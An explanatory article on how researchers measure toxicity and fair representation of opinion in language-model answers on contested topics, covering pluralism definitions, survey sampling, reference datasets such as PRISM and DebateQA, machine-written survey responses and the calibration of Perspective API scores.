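# Measuring whether language models discuss contested topics without toxicity and with fair representation of opinion

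## The two properties measured and how a benchmark tests them

People sometimes ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about contested topics. These are issues such as abortion, gun control or immigration, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, so no single answer is correct. Researchers test the answers for toxicity, which is rude, disrespectful or abusive language, and for representativeness, which is how well the answers reflect the opinions of a specified population.

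Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. Here are four answers a model might give, all invented for the purpose:

- A refusal: "I'd rather not take a position on abortion. You may want to talk it over with people you trust."
- A polite, one-sided answer: "Yes. A woman's right to decide about her own body comes first, and the law should protect it."
- An abusive answer: "Yes, and anyone who says otherwise is a moron who hates women."
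- An answer with several views: "Some people believe that a fetus has a right to life and want to ban nearly all abortions. Others believe that the decision belongs to the pregnant woman. Many would allow abortion early in pregnancy, or after rape, or when the woman's life is in danger."

A low toxicity score is not evidence of fair representation, or vice versa. Only the abusive answer would fail a toxicity test. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, but its users would learn nothing about what anyone thinks. On a test of representativeness, the polite one-sided answer and the abusive one would do equally badly, because they take the same side and leave out the same people. The refusal represents nobody. An answer could also describe every camp's position accurately and still be abusive, if it called every camp stupid.

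How clearly toxicity can be separated from unfair representation of opinion depends on the definition of toxicity, and definitions differ considerably. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public description of Google's automatic toxicity scorer, applies the word to rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The instructions to human raters in *CausalDetox* (2026) list more serious content: hate speech, slurs, threats, harassment, the glorification of violence, and language that demeans people for their identity. "Anyone who disagrees is an idiot" clearly fits the Google definition, but a rater using the *CausalDetox* list might hesitate to call it toxic, although that list does not claim to be complete. *Jagged Judges* (2026) does not count genuine questions about sensitive topics as toxic in themselves,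 but it does count "seemingly neutral statements that serve to marginalize or harm specific groups". Under that definition, a polite answer that takes one side on immigration could count as toxic, which makes the two properties much harder to separate.

Both properties matter in practice because so many people now use chatbots. OpenAI announced at the end of July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half use chatbots, about four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them for news. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 167,382 political conversations among roughly 4.3 million, or only 3.9%. About nine in ten of the users' political messages had a practical purpose, and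 only 11.6% of the political conversations involved taking a stance. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, and most of those wanted to know about candidates or issues. Still, 8% of US adults is roughly 20 million people, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who want help with the decision itself. If one widely used model tends to favor one side of an issue, that slant can recur in all of those conversations.

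### From question to claim

Researchers usually test a model with a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a curated selection of questions and answers that yields an objective measure of performance. That description suits arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each problem comes with the right answer, and the score is the share of problems on which the model's answer matches exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of the score. A contested topic has no right answer to match, so a benchmark has to use evidence about people instead of an answer key. Most of the difficulties in this field come from that substitution.

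Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into the phenomenon researchers want to learn about, a task, a metric, and the claim the researchers then make. A benchmark on contested topics is easier to follow in five steps: the question, the model's answer, the human reference, the scoring rule, and the claim.

Researchers begin with a list of N questions, which they may write themselves, borrow from opinion surveys or collect from real conversations. An open question such as "Should abortion be legal?" needs different scoring rules from a survey item with four options, because it calls for a paragraph rather than a choice.

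They then put each question to the model and record the answer. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they may ask it many times. Instead of using written answers, they may measure the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on models and human disagreement, warns against treating these methods as interchangeable.

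Developers train most chatbots on human preferences, so people have already influenced a chatbot's answers before a benchmark tests them. In the common version of this training, raters score a model's answers. The developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those scores, and then adjust the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that such methods aim at the average preference and treat disagreement among people as noise. The raters also may not resemble the people whose opinions a later test uses as its standard.

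That standard is the human reference, which is the set of opinions, written answers or ratings that researchers collect from people to judge the model's answers. A respondent gives their own opinion, for example that abortion should be legal in most cases. A rater judges a text, for example whether a comment about abortion is rude, and need not reveal any view on abortion. The annotator pool is all the respondents and raters who contributed to a dataset. Toxicity tests depend on raters. For example, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) uses Civil Comments, an archive of comments posted under news articles, and counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. K, the number of ratings per item, is 4 for two thirds of the comments, so two votes are enough to make those comments count as toxic. Tests of representativeness need respondents, and may also need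 raters to judge whether an answer represents a view fairly.

A scoring rule turns the answers and the human reference into a number. People can do the scoring directly, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper substitute is a classifier, a program that learns from texts people have labeled and then assigns a category or score to new ones. Perspective API, for years the usual choice for toxicity, goes out of service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Yue expects language models to do the next measurements. A language model used this way, called a model judge, receives written instructions and a text and returns a verdict. Under one version of the instructions in *Jagged Judges*, the judge rates toxicity from 1 to 5. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a model judge for at least part of the score and 13.0%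 used human ratings. For multiple-choice questions, the scoring rule can be simple arithmetic on the percentages choosing each option.

The last step is to draw a claim from the score, and it is easy to claim too much. If a model's answers to 60 questions average 0.02 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, we can conclude that those answers contained little language that the classifier scores as toxic, but not that the model discusses contested topics fairly. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues offered evidence of it for their benchmark.

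### Three meanings of "representative"

Unlike toxicity, "representative" has no single everyday meaning to start from, and an answer can be representative in one sense but not in another. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three senses, which they group under the name "pluralism". Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets and three hypothetical positions on it: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access.

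In one sense, a representative answer covers the range of views. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains all of them. A plainer name is viewpoint coverage, the share of distinct human viewpoints that one answer represents. A reply that mentions only broad expansion and current access covers two of the three positions on car-free streets. Once a position is inside the window, its popularity doesn't affect the measure, so the result depends heavily on which positions are admitted. Sorensen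 and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window can produce false balance, presenting a fringe position as the equal of a well-supported one. OvertonBench is a benchmark for viewpoint coverage.

A model can also be representative by following a perspective on request, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. In the streets example, the user asks the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the response explains and follows that priority coherently, not just whether it changes. If the request names a group, such as wheelchair users, the model may stereotype the group, and a researcher can detect this only by comparing the response with what members of the group actually think. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal has not requested a perspective, so this kind of representativeness is less directly relevant to the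 four answers above.

The remaining meaning is about proportions. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the people it is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group of people in view. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of people in g who give it. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three street policies, then a model that has to pick one policy, asked 100 times, should pick them about 50, 30 and 20 times. The short name for this is distribution matching.

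A model can do well on proportions and badly on coverage, or the reverse. Imagine a model that argues for one policy in each conversation, with its choices splitting 50/30/20 over many conversations. It matches the residents exactly, but each user hears only one of the three views. A second model describes all three policies every time, which is full coverage, but it always picks broad expansion when a researcher makes it choose, for a split of 100/0/0. Someone simulating a survey would want the first model, while a resident trying to decide would probably be better off with the second. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet all of their definitions. They also note that under proportional matching, a common opinion appears often even if it is harmful.

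### Whose opinions set the standard

Each of these meanings needs a reference population, the people whose opinions set the standard. This is the main point of Wu and Bodhwani's survey. They treat "what should the model do with disagreement?" and "whose judgments define success?" as separate questions, and hold that anyone who claims a model is representative must answer both.

The 50/30/20 split must describe the opinions of a particular group. Suppose that group is all adult residents of the city, while shopkeepers on the affected streets split 15/25/60. A model that returns 50/30/20 then matches the residents but badly misrepresents the shopkeepers. No calculation can settle which group should be the standard, because that is a choice about whom the model should represent. Coverage depends on the same choice. A total ban on cars might have a real following in one city and none in the next,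 so it would belong in the window only for the first.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of reference population: whole populations, countries or regions that a study compares with one another, and subgroups defined by attributes such as age or religion. A model can match opinion at one level and not at another, as their hypothetical example shows. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes, so the overall figure is 50%. A model asked to answer for each group reverses the figures, giving 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall figure is also 50%, which matches the whole population exactly, but its figure for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

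Narrower groups would expose an error of that kind, but each would have fewer respondents, making the estimated human percentages less certain. A gap between a model and a small subgroup may reflect little more than which members of the subgroup happened to answer.

Choosing a target population is especially hard for a general-purpose chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population for a system like ChatGPT would be, but do not offer an answer. Benchmark builders tend to use whatever good data exist. OpinionQA, for instance, takes its standard from Pew surveys of US adults. That is reasonable as long as the claims are limited to US adults, but a user in Nairobi or Osaka can learn very little from the results.

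Wu and Bodhwani propose that every result report at least which kind of representativeness it concerns, the reference population and how the researchers sampled it, how they collected the human judgments, how they obtained the model's responses, and which metric they used. Under that rule, "the model is representative" would have to become something closer to "when it had to choose among three street policies, 100 times over, the model chose each about as often as a random sample of the city's adults did in a spring 2026 survey".

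## Choosing the questions and collecting human reference answers

The choice of questions can change which model looks best. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations on controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

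### Where contested questions come from

Opinion polls are the easiest source to defend. Pollsters have tested the wording, and every question comes with the percentage of people who chose each option, which is why OpinionQA builds on Pew's surveys. But a poll covers only the issues that a pollster thought worth the cost in a given year, and respondents can't choose a position the pollster did not foresee. Polls also usually don't record people's reasons. If 60% of respondents want abortion to be legal in most cases, we still don't know which arguments they would want a chatbot to mention.

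Real conversations show what people ask in their own words. IssueBench, a test for slant, uses prompts based on such conversations, and DELPHI collected controversial questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. However, political questions are rare in chatbot logs, and the people who ask them are chatbot users rather than the general public.

Kirk and colleagues got around this scarcity by asking participants to discuss controversial topics. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something "controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country". Participants brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and gender identity in the controversial conversations, and recipes and travel tips in the open ones. Americans raised abortion more often than participants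 from any other region, so the questions collected also depend on the participants' nationalities.

Wikipedia is another source of contested topics. Its editors can flag an article as breaking the site's neutrality rule, and they keep a list of controversial issues. Both record disputes among editors over how an article should read, so they would include a long dispute over whether to write Kiev or Kyiv but may miss a tax that divides voters if editors agree on its article.

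Debate websites supply both questions and arguments. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, used ProCon, a site run by Britannica, whose staff research and compile arguments for and against. In October 2022 it had 72 active topics, with a median of four arguments per side. They concede that a two-sided format can omit important nuance. On abortion, for example, neither side represents someone who would allow it only in the first twelve weeks.

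Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, also started from ProCon, along with a university library's list of topics. They picked 89 topics by hand for SHQ-NPOV, a set of questions and answers on sensitive subjects. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus and topics that call some people's dignity into question. They relied on the source lists and the agreement of their own writers, not on polls, to decide whether the public was divided. The selection is openly American, including topics such as sanctuary cities and the electoral college.

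The largest collection of this kind is *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 2,281 questions from DELPHI, 434 from an earlier dataset called ConflictingQA and 1,758 from nine websites, including a page of funny debate topics. Removing duplicates and questions with too little material on the web left 2,941. About a fifth belong to clusters on presidents and elections, and the sample questions for those clusters are about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Other questions are about facts rather than values, such as "Does birth order influence personality traits?" and "How do crop circles form?" Xu and colleagues use the crop-circle question to illustrate their method, and one of the viewpoints they include is that extraterrestrials made the circles. An answer that omitted this viewpoint would lose credit, so the scoring encourages the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues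 warned about.

### Random, quota and convenience samples

After choosing the questions, researchers recruit people to answer them. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and the researcher decides whom to invite. Pew, for instance, recruits its American panel mainly by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, and the panelists answer fixed questions about their own views. Researchers still have to correct for the people who decline, but they can calculate the sampling error, and they need fewer assumptions than with any other method to support a claim like "about 60% of US adults agree".

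In a quota sample, researchers set a target number for each group, say 150 women and 150 men, and accept volunteers until every group is full. PRISM recruited this way through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the British and American samples as 300 people each, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies and balanced them by gender where they could. The participants were born in 75 countries, but outside the British and American samples there were only about 900 people across more than 70 countries, or roughly a dozen per country. All the participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

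A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as students, colleagues or the regulars of an online forum. It can show that a view exists, but not how common the view is, even if the sample is large.

When a sample has the wrong mix of groups, researchers can partly correct it by weighting. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's opinion as a sum over groups that do not overlap and together include everyone:

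P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g(x) · P_H(y | x, g)

Here w_g(x) is group g's share of the population, and P_H(y | x, g) is, as before, the share of that group giving answer y. Suppose graduates are 40% of a city's adults but 60% of the volunteers, and that 70% of the graduate volunteers and 50% of the others favor car-free streets. The unweighted result is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. Weighting by the city's actual proportions gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

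That correction assumes that graduates who sign up for paid surveys think like graduates who don't. If only 60% of all the city's graduates favor car-free streets, and the figure for everyone else is right, the true result is 54%, and weighting by education won't reveal the error. Quotas depend on the same assumption, and adding more traits makes it more plausible but doesn't remove it. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They had the polling company YouGov match each national sample on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. These samples are a much better basis for national claims than PRISM's quotas, although YouGov's panelists are also volunteers.

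### Reference answers in writing

For an open question, a researcher needs to know what a good paragraph would contain, as well as the percentages. Hoffmann and colleagues had people write the paragraphs. The four writers were three women and a man living in Brazil, France and the United States. One was an atheist, one a Catholic, one a Jew and one a Muslim. They followed Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which requires articles to describe disputes without taking sides. Each writer researched a topic, in some cases by contacting relatives or friends with radically different views, and drafted one or two paragraphs. Usually two colleagues criticized the draft, and the writer revised it until they approved. If they still did not approve after two rounds of revision, the team dropped the example. Researching and drafting three neutral answers took an hour or two. The writers also deliberately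 wrote one-sided answers, alternating between positions they held and positions they opposed, because some training methods can use bad examples.

The finished set has 300 entries, each with a question, an answer, links to sources and a neutrality score from 0 to 5. Ten outside workers in the United States and four in-house experts scored the answers, with three to five people rating each one. On lowering the drinking age, a one-sided complaint about the law scored 0, an answer that described only the movement for change scored 2, and an answer with a brief argument from each side scored 4. An average of 3 or more counts as neutral, and 172 of the answers reached it. Answers that cover a single perspective or use insulting language fall in the lowest band, so a very low score could mean either slant or toxicity.

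An answer that does well against SHQ-NPOV follows one written neutrality policy as trained readers apply it, but it may not reflect public opinion. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should indicate how much support each view has, but no one on the project measured support. Hoffmann and colleagues also deliberately departed from Wikipedia by giving widespread moral positions the same standing as scientific studies. They acknowledge that four people cannot represent every background (all four were between 20 and 40, with similar incomes), and they leave open how best to find the perspectives an answer should include.

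DebateQA's reference answers look similar, but GPT-4 wrote them. Each question has several partial answers, each of which states one viewpoint in a sentence and then explains it in up to 300 words. To write them, GPT-4 first turned each question into search queries. Xu and colleagues then kept the three to five most relevant pages from web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu, .gov and .org, although anyone can register a .org address. GPT-4 listed the viewpoints in those pages and expanded each one.

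In the final step, three professional annotators, paid above the local minimum wage, made two yes-or-no judgments about each partial answer: whether the web pages supported it, and whether it addressed the question from a particular perspective. Their agreement was 0.66 on the first judgment and 0.60 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues deleted the 767 partial answers that at least two annotators rejected, leaving 10,873, or about 3.7 per question.

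"Human-annotated" therefore means that people checked the text. Nobody gave their own opinion at any stage, and the dataset has no reference population. A good score is evidence that an answer covers the viewpoints GPT-4 found in a handful of web pages. Xu and colleagues found gaps in those lists of viewpoints. One model's answer included the legitimate point that giving animals legal personality might make animal populations harder to manage, but the point earned no credit because it was not on the list. A view can also count twice. On birth order, one partial answer is that it has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" personality traits, and another is that it has no effect on four of those five.

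Chang and colleagues left the choice of viewpoints to ProCon's editors. They gave a model one to three arguments per side and had it write a balanced answer. Ten outside annotators, hired through a provider that charged $49 an hour, then judged whether the answer had dropped or invented any arguments. The annotators' majority verdict matched the researchers' labels 94% of the time for dropped arguments and 90% for invented ones. Agreement was high for such a sensitive subject, probably because the annotators only had to compare an answer with a list and did not have to decide whether the list was fair.

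Discussions scraped from the web are cheaper still, and their wording and arguments are natural because people wrote them for one another rather than for a researcher. Kirk and colleagues note that the cost of collecting feedback encourages researchers to scrape preferences from sites such as Reddit. But forum users choose where to post, moderators delete some of what they write, and a few enthusiasts can fill a thread. A thread in which 90% of the comments oppose a gun law is therefore good evidence of how opponents argue, but almost none of how many people oppose the law.

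### Ratings of model answers

PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, instead ask people to judge what models write.

In PRISM, each participant completed a survey about their background, their values and how an AI should behave, and then started conversations with language models. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two replies at each further turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, because they wanted participants to apply their own standards. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies,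 all collected in late 2023.

Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators in the five countries that the YouGov survey covered. Zhang and colleagues hired them through a data-labeling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and gave them training and attention tests. Annotators chose the best of four replies to prompts set by the researchers and to prompts of their own, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

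For contested topics, the most useful feature of Community Alignment is that at least ten annotators judged the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see how people split over identical material. In PRISM, only one person judged each set of replies, so two participants who rated replies on abortion differently were also reading different texts. However, the median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations after training, against six in PRISM, and people with that much practice may no longer react as an ordinary user would.

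Ratings can show which of the available replies a group of people prefers, but they are weak evidence of what those people think about the issue. An opponent of abortion might rate a clear summary of both sides above a clumsy defense of their own position. Style also affects ratings. PRISM participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser degree, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, which leaves little room for a second or third viewpoint. OvertonBench addresses opinion more directly by asking people how well a reply represents their own view.

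### Views that nobody offered

People can rate only the answers they are shown. If a model answers the abortion question four times and defends legal abortion every time, an opponent of abortion who has to choose one will probably pick the mildest. The dataset will then record a preference for an answer that this person disagrees with.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often something like this happens. Their YouGov respondents each saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. Most sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of values. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. In all five countries, people's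 choices spread widely over both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive region, which contains only 41% of the human scores. Even when four replies were sampled from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival one.

The team then tested whether the gap matters for training. They took PRISM's questions and had a GPT-4o judge act as a rater with fixed values, such as traditional values, and always choose the reply closest to them. With PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, the models fine-tuned on these choices did little better than chance when the judge compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The team then instructed a single model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. Models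 fine-tuned on choices among those replies won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons. Since the same judge made all the choices, the improvement must have come from the replies. PRISM's original replies were too similar to one another, and its careful recruitment could not make up for that.

Community Alignment therefore uses the diverse-values instruction for three of the four replies in each opening turn. This helps, but 40% of the sets written this way for the survey's everyday requests still had no traditional reply, and 47% had no survival reply. The instruction also leaves the meaning of "diverse" to the model, so a position that the model rarely produces, or caricatures, may still never reach the annotators.

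### Answers that a machine wrote

Most of these methods assume that a person wrote or chose the answer. That assumption can be wrong if a program completes the whole survey, or if a real participant pastes in a chatbot's reply.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that an AI agent can complete a survey on its own. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the agent's answers as indistinguishable from a person's. Westwood's abstract, which the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces, calls the threat to online surveys potentially existential. The experiment did not measure how often AI agents answer real surveys.

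In the best count so far, researchers led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies that supply survey participants were probably not human (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. In a trial, their detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. Prolific built the detector, paid for the study and sells access to participants, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, reply that the warnings are overstated and conflate different risks.

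Pasting seems to be more common, but estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite earlier estimates of AI use by 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarizing task, by 34% of participants in an online survey who admitted it, and in roughly 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys since ChatGPT's release. In their own survey about drones and privacy, run in the summer of 2025, they flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are very small, and nobody knows for certain which answers a machine wrote, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

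*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study, observed AI use directly. In it, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and work records. Of their 712,930 submissions, 7,100 involved help from ChatGPT (1.00%, 95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. However, selecting regular ChatGPT users biases the estimate upward.

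The best guess for the rate of assisted submissions in a typical Prolific study seems to be in the low single digits, in percent. The rate may be higher for contested topics, because more than half of the assisted submissions involved a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference, and assistance was more likely in longer tasks. Assistance wasn't limited to essays, since 53% of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's own detector does not check.

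How much damage a given rate does depends on how far the machine's answers differ from people's. If c is the share of machine-written answers, h the percentage of people who say yes and m the percentage of machine answers that say yes, the survey will report

(1 − c)·h + c·m

With h = 50 and m = 90, a rate of 1% moves the result to 50.4%, which hardly matters. A rate of 8% moves it to 53.2%. A rate of 83.7% moves it to 83.5%, and the survey then mostly measures a chatbot's answers.

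Free-text answers are also a problem because respondents may use chatbots to write them. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found machine-written answers to be more uniform and more positive than human ones, especially when sensitive questions ask people to describe social groups. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the answers flagged as machine-written touched on more themes than the others (a median of four against one) but resembled one another more closely. A reference for viewpoint coverage most needs to capture angry, odd or unpopular opinions, which a chatbot is likely to soften or leave out. A model tested against a reference that includes chatbot answers would also look more representative than it is, because a similar model would have written some of the supposedly human answers.

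Simple countermeasures help a little. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to about 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were then low in quality, either irrelevant or a bare "yes" or "no" to an open question. Workers currently have little financial reason to comply. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies paid for all of them. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers across many studies instead of checking one answer at a time. Removing the 21 heaviest AI users from their data would have cut the rate of use from 1.00% to 0.40%.

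## Scoring toxicity with automatic classifiers

A toxicity test needs no reference answer for each question, because a rater can usually judge rudeness from the text itself. But human scoring is expensive, and long exposure to abuse can harm the raters, so since 2017 many researchers have used Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 use it to score or test language models, 50 to measure the tone of online discussions, and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. The other 101 test or criticize the tool itself. Much of the published evidence on the toxicity of language models therefore depends on one classifier, which Jigsaw will shut down at the end of 2026.

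### How a comment becomes a score

Perspective takes a piece of text and returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, along with separate scores for traits such as insults, threats and profanity. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews and public documents to reconstruct how Jigsaw built it. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label per comment. It then trained a neural network, a program that learns statistical patterns from examples, to predict the label from the comment's words.

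Jigsaw later replaced that network with a model that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. The new model processes single bytes instead of whole words, which helps it handle misspellings and emoji. Its training set had 38 million labeled records, heavily skewed toward English, from texts that Perspective's users had submitted for scoring.

The early labels do not quite match the published definition of toxicity, which requires language that is both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. The crowd workers' instructions also included comments "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either trait was enough. This mismatch, which Hartmann and colleagues criticize, matters for contested topics. For example, a woman who has had an abortion might well leave a discussion after reading a courteous argument that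 abortion is killing, and a worker who followed the instructions could have labeled that argument toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's score doesn't correspond to agreement among raters, although its documentation, as quoted by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, equates a score of 0.8 with "8 out of 10 people" finding the comment toxic. Merging ten ratings into one label can hide whether raters disagreed or all found the comment toxic.

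Rieder and Skop explain that the score estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, so it doesn't measure severity either. "You're a bit of an idiot" could score higher than a veiled threat because more readers would recognize it as rude.

Even as a probability, the score needs correcting. Jigsaw normalizes it on a set of comments of which half are toxic, and in most real collections the share is much smaller. Suppose that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in the real collection as in Jigsaw's set, and that the same is true of non-toxic texts. Then a text with score s is toxic with probability

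p = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·(1 − r))

where r is the share of toxic texts in the collection. In a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, a score of 0.7 means a probability of 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. If only one in a hundred of a chatbot's answers is toxic, the same score means about 2%. A score of 0.5 gives p = r, so it is no evidence of toxicity at all.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgments of tweets to candidates in Britain's 2017 election. They took 1,000 tweets, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators judge each one. Perspective ranked the tweets well, scoring a random toxic tweet higher than a random non-toxic one about 90% of the time. But when a tweet scored about 0.7, there was only a 20% chance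 that most annotators would call it toxic.

Results also depend heavily on the cutoff. For one candidate, Ivan Lewis, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the number of tweets counted as abusive from two to ten. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the scores can be used to rank texts but that the distances between them mean little. A text that scores 0.8 is not twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4, or twice as likely to be toxic.

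### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

The best-known toxicity test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), dates from a time when language models mostly continued a text instead of answering questions. It takes 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and uses the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The continuations differ because the model picks words partly at random. Perspective then scores each continuation.

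Gehman and colleagues summarize the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. With s_ij as the score of continuation j of prompt i, and N prompts:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j s_ij

Toxicity probability = (1/N) · (number of prompts i with max_j s_ij ≥ 0.5)

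Here are invented scores for three prompts, with five continuations each to keep the table small.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.04, 0.07, 0.31, 0.06, 0.09 | 0.31 | No |
| C | 0.55, 0.20, 0.71, 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.61, and toxicity probability is 2/3, or 67%. Yet only 4 of the 15 continuations (27%) score 0.5 or more. Both measures depend on the worst of many attempts, so they are useful to a company worried about a single offensive output but are a poor guide to how toxic a typical output is.

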